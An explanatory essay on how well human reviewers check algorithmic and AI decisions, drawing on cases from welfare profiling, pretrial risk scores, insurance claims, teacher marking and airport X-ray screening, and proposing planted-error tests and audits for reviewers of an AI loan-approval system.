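Some officials can change a computer's result but hardly ever do. From 2014, Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people and entered their answers into a program that assigned each person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help they could get, and people with the third profile got very little. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

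In Spain, police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a violent partner or former partner will attack a woman again. An officer completes a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level that helps to determine how much protection the woman receives. The Eticas Foundation, which conducted an external audit of the system in 2022, reported that officers, who could raise the calculated level but not lower it, kept it in 95% of cases.

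This restriction makes sense because underestimating the risk can lead to a woman's death, while overestimating it mainly wastes police time. It works like a single veto that applies only to underestimates. But officers have to be willing to use it, and if they think a higher level will require patrols the station can't staff, they have a reason to leave the score alone.

### A judge who disagreed with the score

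*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score in a working court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, a written promise that needs no deposit. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors, including age and criminal history, to predict whether the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns these predictions into a recommendation. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half.

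| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it. Showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%, so most of the agreement is not a sign of deference. A judge who required cash bail just as often, but picked the defendants at random, would have agreed with the recommendation 57% of the time by chance.

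Nobody learns whether a person who had to post cash bail would have returned to court without it, so it is hard to tell whether the judge was right to disagree with the score. Randomisation still lets us compare the judge's errors with and without the score. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 defendants, and an unknown number N in each would return to court on a signature bond. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 740 people, of whom 600 return and 140 don't. The judge's errors are these 140, plus the N − 600 people who had to post cash bail unnecessarily, which makes N − 460. With the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 605 return and 145 don't, which also makes N − 460 errors. We can compare the two totals without knowing N because random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

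In the trial, seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. Always following it would have led to more mistakes than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for too many people who didn't need it. The judge's frequent disagreement therefore seems reasonable, though the trial covered only one county and the analysis used interim data.

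### Which judges beat the algorithm

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on judges and risk scores. They find that judges often overrule the scores, that the scores have at most modest effects on decisions, and that there is no sign of judges relying on them too much. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. The review reports that judges in the Wisconsin trial followed the score 70% of the time, but the trial's own counts give 75.5%.

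Judges who frequently overrule an algorithm may still make worse decisions than it would. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, only some did better than the algorithm's recommendations, though both the better and worse performers used information beyond the score. The better performers were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The worse performers more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. In another study, judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, apparently because they gave too much weight to the current charge.

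Reviewers who overrule an algorithm may correct some of its mistakes but also add bias of their own. When Virginia's judges departed from the tool's advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

Judges may defer less than insurance doctors because they have better reasons and more freedom to disagree. A judge hears from the defendant or a lawyer, gives the decision in public and doesn't need the algorithm's owner to approve it. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors saw no patient records and received a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The risk scores judges see are also fairly weak predictors. Given one person who went on to offend or miss court and one who didn't, the pretrial tools in one review rated the first as riskier only 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Judges might defer more to a tool that was usually right,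 since the groups who saw COMPAS predictions deferred even to a mediocre tool.

### Teachers and a mark that was too low

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether the source of a mistake affects how people correct it. The study showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. Each of the five answers was labelled correct or incorrect. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four correct answers made the fair mark 8, and too lenient in the other, where one correct answer made it 2.

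| Version | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the remaining error was 0.30 points (22%) larger. For the lenient mark, the AI label made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size in either direction.

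Seeing an existing mark influenced teachers more than who had supposedly given it. The mark was three points off, and teachers left roughly half of that error in place in the harsh version and about 60% in the lenient one, whoever had supposedly given it. They could have worked out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. Some may have been careless, since this was an online survey that paid 50 cents to charity, and some may have thought partly wrong answers deserved partial credit. Still, a second teacher who sees the first mark will probably start from it too, so a school that wants an independent second opinion should hide the mark, whether it came from software or a colleague.

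Deference to the harsh AI mark was clearest among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, though the differences between groups were uncertain. A school might choose such teachers to oversee its marking software.

The experiment also shows that counting how often people overrule a machine can mislead. A teacher who changes the 5 to a 6 has overruled it, but two thirds of the error remains. For decisions on a scale, such as marks, prices and prison sentences, an organisation needs to measure how far the final answer is from the right one.

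### Why agreement rates prove little

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. One reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong ones and nothing else. Another rejects 40 recommendations at random, which on average include two wrong ones. Both agree with the AI 96% of the time, but the first catches 80% of its errors and the second catches 4%. The first reviewer raises the number of right decisions from 950 to 990, and the second lowers it to 914.

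In general, the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects is

o = e × c + (1 − e) × f,

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the catch rate and f is the false rejection rate. An organisation that counts rejections knows only o. Even if it also knows e, it has one equation with two unknowns, so many combinations of good and bad checking fit the same number.

In the equation, c can't exceed o/e, because a reviewer can't catch more errors than the total number of rejections. If one Polish profile in ten was wrong, staff who changed fewer than 1% of profiles caught fewer than 10% of the errors, even if every change was right. If VioGén's level was too low in one case in ten, officers who raised 5% of levels caught at most half of those errors. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption in both cases. A very low rejection rate can therefore show that reviewers miss most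 errors, but only if the error rate is roughly known.

A high rejection rate does not prove that reviewers catch most errors. If the random reviewer rejected 300 recommendations instead of 40, they would still catch only 30% of the errors and would block 285 correct recommendations.

Agreement between reviewers has the same weakness. A manager who rewards it would favor two reviewers who approve everything, since they agree with each other 100% of the time. Two careful reviewers who independently catch 80% of the 50 errors agree in 98.4% of cases, because each sometimes catches an error that the other misses.

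### What review times can rule out

The time reviewers spend on each case is more useful than how often they agree with the machine, but mostly as evidence that no check took place. If a proper check takes at least t seconds and reviewers average m seconds per case, they can properly check at most m/t of the cases. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, or 20 minutes per 1,000 claims. If it takes five minutes to read a patient's file and compare it with the coverage policy, they could have done this for at most four claims in 1,000, with no time left for the other 996. Even at ten seconds per claim, the medical director who denied 121,000 claims could have read at most about 3% of the files.

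The right minimum review time depends on the task. Radiologists in the German screening study spent a median of 16 seconds on images that the software had labelled normal, which may be enough for them. Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes, but not to judge whether a patient needed a blood test. An organisation can find a sensible minimum by timing skilled reviewers who can't see the AI's answer and who know that someone will check their work.

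An average review time can also mislead. If a doctor signs 49 claims in ten seconds and then spends an hour on the fiftieth, the average is over a minute, even though 49 patients got no review. A separate record for each case, like the loan panel's, avoids this problem.

Long review times are very weak evidence of careful review, since a file may be open with no one reading it, as in the loan example. A reviewer can also read every page while looking only for reasons to agree. If an employer requires at least three minutes per case, reviewers may simply wait before they click. Paperwork may also make disagreeing take longer. If approval takes one click and rejection needs a written justification, rejections will look more thorough, and reviewers will have a reason to avoid them. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove that incentive.

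Proper checking may also use up the time that the AI was supposed to save. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) describes a trial at selected UK universities and colleges. Initial results suggested that AI marking may save academics no time in the long run if they stay in charge of it. If an organisation has already counted on the savings, its reviewers will be under pressure to sign off faster.

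### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and objected to them on two grounds. First, the policies expect people to notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct them reliably, which people mostly can't do. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of those who chose the algorithm.

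Green wants to reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review and reject the proposal.

Defenders of human discretion reply that some relevant facts will never be in the data. Several of the Greek teachers made this point in their comments, and one asked whether an AI could take account of a student's absence through illness or lessons missed because a teacher was away. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly note that a judge may see things that a risk score can't capture, such as remorse. On this view, removing human reviewers because most perform badly would also remove the only means of responding to an unusual case. The judges who beat the algorithm are evidence that some people use their discretion well.

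This is a good argument for discretion where reviewers have more information than the machine and the time to use it. It doesn't apply to a medical director who sees only two codes and a button. It also doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence, since the judges who did worse than the algorithm had the same freedom as those who did better. Under Green's proposal, an agency could keep its reviewers if it showed that they catch enough errors to make up for the correct decisions they wrongly overrule.

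Cigna could have run such a test by drawing 300 PxDx denials at random and asking outside doctors to judge each claim from the full patient file, without seeing the first decision. If 5% of the denials were wrong, the sample would have estimated the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. At five minutes per file, the review would have taken 25 hours, a quarter of the 100 hours Cigna's doctors spent signing the 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each.

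## Airport screening: testing reviewers with planted errors

An audit like the one Cigna could have run finds missed errors only after the decisions have taken effect. Airports test their reviewers during ordinary work by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners, the officers who check these images, don't know when a test is coming. The airport knows where it has put each fake weapon, so it can calculate each screener's hit rate, the share of fake weapons they catch.

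### How threat image projection works

This technique, threat image projection (TIP), has two versions. In one, software merges an X-ray picture of a weapon with the image of the bag on the belt. In the other, it shows a complete image of a different bag that contains a weapon, which works only if the screener can't see the real bags. The screener decides as usual and then sees a message revealing the test.

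Many countries require TIP. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the rules for it in the EU. The software must give no hint before the screener decides. It must then show a message with the test image, whether or not the screener caught the weapon. Screeners log in with their own identifier, and the software stores each person's results for at least 12 months. National authorities check that the images are realistic and up to date.

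Some airports also use software that clears simple images without showing them to anyone. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this software must not clear test images. If it did, the airport would be testing the software instead of the screener.

A low score usually leads to training. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to work. *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), describes a similar US practice in 2016. Managers checked results monthly and sent anyone below a secret target to training. Screeners could lose their jobs over a separate annual test, but only after failing part of it two or three times.

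### What a high hit rate can hide

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of test images, and cites earlier figures of about 80% and 90%. In a 2015 test by the Department of Homeland Security, US checkpoints failed to stop 95% of dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. The two results aren't directly comparable because the undercover testers also tested the equipment and procedures. Still, an airport can't assume that a screener who catches 88% of test images would stop 88% of real weapons.

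One reason is that some test images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About a third showed a weapon in a physically odd position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe, or in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. A screener who learns to spot these oddities will score higher without getting better at finding real weapons.

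### Why people miss rare targets

Real weapons are very rare in airport baggage, and people are more likely to miss a target when they seldom see one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, participants look at a long series of images and report whether each contains a target, while the researchers vary how many do. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become rare. In one simulated baggage task, lowering the share of bags with a weapon from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

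People might miss more targets because they become worse at recognising them, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Researchers separate these explanations by calculating sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from harmless images:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, F is the share of harmless images that a person wrongly reports, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. If someone just becomes more reluctant to report targets, H and F both fall and d′ stays the same.

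Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much more reluctant to report targets when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change consistently. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. People also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

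Someone who reviews an accurate AI is in a similar position, because most of its recommendations contain no errors. Most of these experiments involved searching images, so the effect may be smaller or larger for loan files.

In the combined studies, people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every image whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. TIP partly avoids this problem because the EU rules require no message when a screener clears an ordinary bag.

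### Practice bursts and second searchers

In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of practice, with many targets and with feedback, into a long task with few targets and no feedback. Participants searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a weapon, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained one. Their miss rate on the ordinary bags was no higher than during the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms.

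A later experiment gave airport screeners five sets of images, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners did better on that set and stayed better on the fifth. In this experiment, their sensitivity improved too. But the benefit of a burst of banned objects can fade within a few dozen images.

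Panels may share a weakness found in pairs of searchers: when one person missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, therefore tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. They compared double reading with arbitration to an arrangement in which one person searched each image and spent the time saved on planted targets. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

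The planted targets led to more hits but also more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. In the first experiment, people also took longer to clear an image when targets were planted (22.8 seconds, compared with 13.5). The participants were young adults searching for letters and blurred discs. Only 14 acted as first readers in each experiment, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. The result is still a good reason to keep a second reader even when planted errors are available.

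Reviewers who become more willing to reject AI recommendations can block many more correct ones for each extra error they catch. Suppose a loan reviewer catches 60% of wrong recommendations and rejects 3% of correct ones. If the reviewer becomes more willing to reject but no better at recognising errors, raising the catch rate to 75% would also raise the false rejection rate to about 7%. Among 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, the reviewer would catch three more errors and block about 41 more correct recommendations. That is worthwhile only if a missed error costs at least 14 times as much as a blocked correct recommendation.

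Another remedy is to change the question reviewers answer. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants had to pick the object most like a target in every image, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect in three experiments with about 40 people each. A bank could similarly ask its analysts to name the weakest claim in every AI recommendation before they vote, then use planted errors to test whether this helps.

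### Planting errors in a loan queue

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, recommends a similar test for people who oversee AI agents. An organisation adds invented failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses to the approval queue and measures how many the reviewers catch.

A planted error should look like a mistake the AI would make. For the loan panel, the bank could take an old file, remove the page that mentions the client's guarantee, and have the AI write a recommendation from the rest. The reviewers would get that recommendation with the complete file. It would have the AI's usual style and confidence, which a person inventing the error might not reproduce. Before using the test, the bank should check that a skilled analyst with plenty of time can find the error from the file.

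The bank also needs control files, which go through the same preparation but contain a correct recommendation. Without them, an analyst could get a perfect score by rejecting every file. Controls also keep analysts from treating signs of editing, such as an unusual case number, as proof of an error.

The errors should vary in type, difficulty and the harm they would cause. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people found a rare tool more often if other tools appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles didn't help them find a rare gun. Analysts who practise on mixed-up company names may get no better at finding hidden guarantees. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which used millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening, found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. If every planted error would cost the bank €500,000, its analysts might also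 learn to ignore smaller errors.

A planted case must never lead to a payment or a letter. The safest design uses fictional clients and keeps a list of planted cases that the reviewers can't see. After the vote, the router sends these cases to a node that only records the result. The payment and letter nodes should also check the list, and not run if they can't read it, so that a single routing mistake can't release any money.

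To keep reviewers from learning the pattern, the bank should insert test cases at random times and avoid reusing a case with the same person. Someone outside the panel should manage the list of test cases. In a panel with blind votes, the software should reveal the test only after everyone has voted, or the first reviewer could warn the others. It should then reveal the test promptly, before anyone calls the fictional client or reports a suspected fraud.

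### Protecting reviewers from bad luck

A low score may be due to chance. Suppose a bank plants ten errors a month and requires each analyst to catch at least seven. An analyst who catches 80% on average will fall short in about 12% of months, and has a 79% chance of falling short at least once in a year. If the bank disciplined analysts after one bad month, it would eventually punish most of its good ones.

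It would be fairer to use a single month's result only for feedback and training, and judge performance over a longer period. Reviewers should be able to challenge a planted error, and if experienced colleagues agree that nobody could have found it, the bank should remove it from everyone's score.

If everyone's catch rate falls on busy days, the problem is probably the workload. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the catch rate on planted errors alongside measures such as approvals per hour. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down or add reviewers. Under EU airport rules, screeners normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then stop for at least ten minutes, according to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a security research newsletter.

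Someone also has to collect the test results. In 2016, GAO found that some US airports hadn't sent complete TIP data to the national database, partly because their software was incompatible. This limited what the government could learn about screeners' training needs. TSA has since carried out GAO's recommendation to fix the problem.

### What 60 planted errors can show

If a reviewer catches 45 of 60 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 75%. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 60 errors of the same kind would give a slightly different result. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

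(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 63% to 84%. With 240 planted errors and the same catch rate, it would shrink to 69% to 80%, so halving its width takes about four times as many tests.

Results are much less precise for smaller groups of errors. If the 60 errors include 20 hidden guarantees and the reviewer catches 15 of them, the interval for that type runs from 53% to 89%. It is also hard to compare reviewers. If a colleague catches 39 of another 60 errors, or 65%, the ten-point difference could easily be chance.

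To find out what a second reviewer adds, the bank has to give both reviewers the same planted errors and record their votes separately. This table shows a possible result for 60 errors.

| | Second reviewer catches it | Second reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches it | 30 | 6 |
| First reviewer misses it | 6 | 18 |

Each reviewer catches 36 errors, or 60%, and both catch the same 30, or 50%. The correlation between their votes is

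r = (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.60) / (0.60 × 0.40) = 0.58.

The numerator is how much more often both reviewers catch an error than they would if they were independent. The denominator scales the result so that two reviewers who always catch the same errors have a correlation of one. By the earlier formula, this pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent reviewers.

Under a single veto, the pair catches 42 of the 60 errors, or 70%. Independent reviewers with the same individual rates would catch 84%. The 95% interval for the pair's result is about 57% to 80%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

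The most useful figure for choosing a second reviewer is how many of the first reviewer's misses they catch. Here, the second reviewer catches six of 24. Suppose another colleague catches only 30 of the 60 errors, including 15 that the first reviewer missed. With a single veto, the first reviewer and this colleague would together catch 51 errors, or 85%. The bank should choose the colleague, even though their own catch rate is ten points lower. Choosing by agreement rate would favor the original pair, who agree on 48 of the 60 errors, while the new pair agree on only 24.

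The correlation also depends on which errors the bank plants. Suppose half are so obvious that both reviewers catch all of them, and each reviewer independently catches 20% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, and the correlation is 0.67, but the second reviewer raises the catch rate on the difficult errors from 20% to 36%. A bank that looked only at the overall correlation might underestimate how much the second reviewer helps with difficult errors.

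### When planted errors mislead

The most serious objection is that planted errors may not resemble the AI's real ones. An organisation can plant only the kinds of error that it has already discovered or can imagine, so if the AI makes other kinds, the measured catch rate will probably be too high. Having the AI write the faulty recommendation makes the error more realistic, but someone still has to decide what to remove from the file.

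Testing also takes time and attention. If a loan file takes half an hour to review, 60 files with planted errors and 60 controls would take each analyst 60 hours. On a panel that decides 200 loans a year, more than a third of the files would be fake. TIP suits airports better because screeners check many bags and decide on each in seconds. A small panel could use fewer tests and combine several years of results, but it would find problems more slowly.

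Some reviewers may resent the deception, or suspect that every difficult file is a test. The organisation can reduce this problem by announcing the programme and its consequences in advance and keeping only the timing secret. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because they thought a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. The organisation should also tell reviewers to treat a suspected test like any other case.

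A later audit can find real errors, including ones that nobody thought to plant. Reid and colleagues suggest rejudging past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing the answers with reviewers' decisions under their normal workload. They also recommend asking reviewers to reconstruct completed workflows, including what evidence the agents used and where a person could have intervened. This can show whether a reviewer understood the case, which a correct vote alone can't.

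Audits give less precise results when real errors are rare. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 60% of errors, and 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer rejects about 41 recommendations, 12 of them wrong, and approves 959, eight of them wrong. Suppose auditors check every rejection and a random 300 of the approvals, and find three errors among the approvals. The reviewer could plausibly have missed anywhere from three to about 24 errors in total, which would mean a catch rate between 33% and 80%. This is less precise than the result from 60 planted errors, although the auditors had to read 341 files. An organisation that can do both should use planted errors to track changes in attention and audits to find out which errors to plant next.

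Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions for people, which helps them stay engaged and keep their skills. The bank could choose 5% of its loans at random and have analysts decide them without seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI would still make one, and a senior analyst would examine every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the AI. The bank would learn how well its analysts decide on their own, and might find AI errors that the analysts would have approved if they had seen the recommendation first. Errors that the AI and the analysts both make would stay hidden, so the senior analyst should also check a few cases where they agree.
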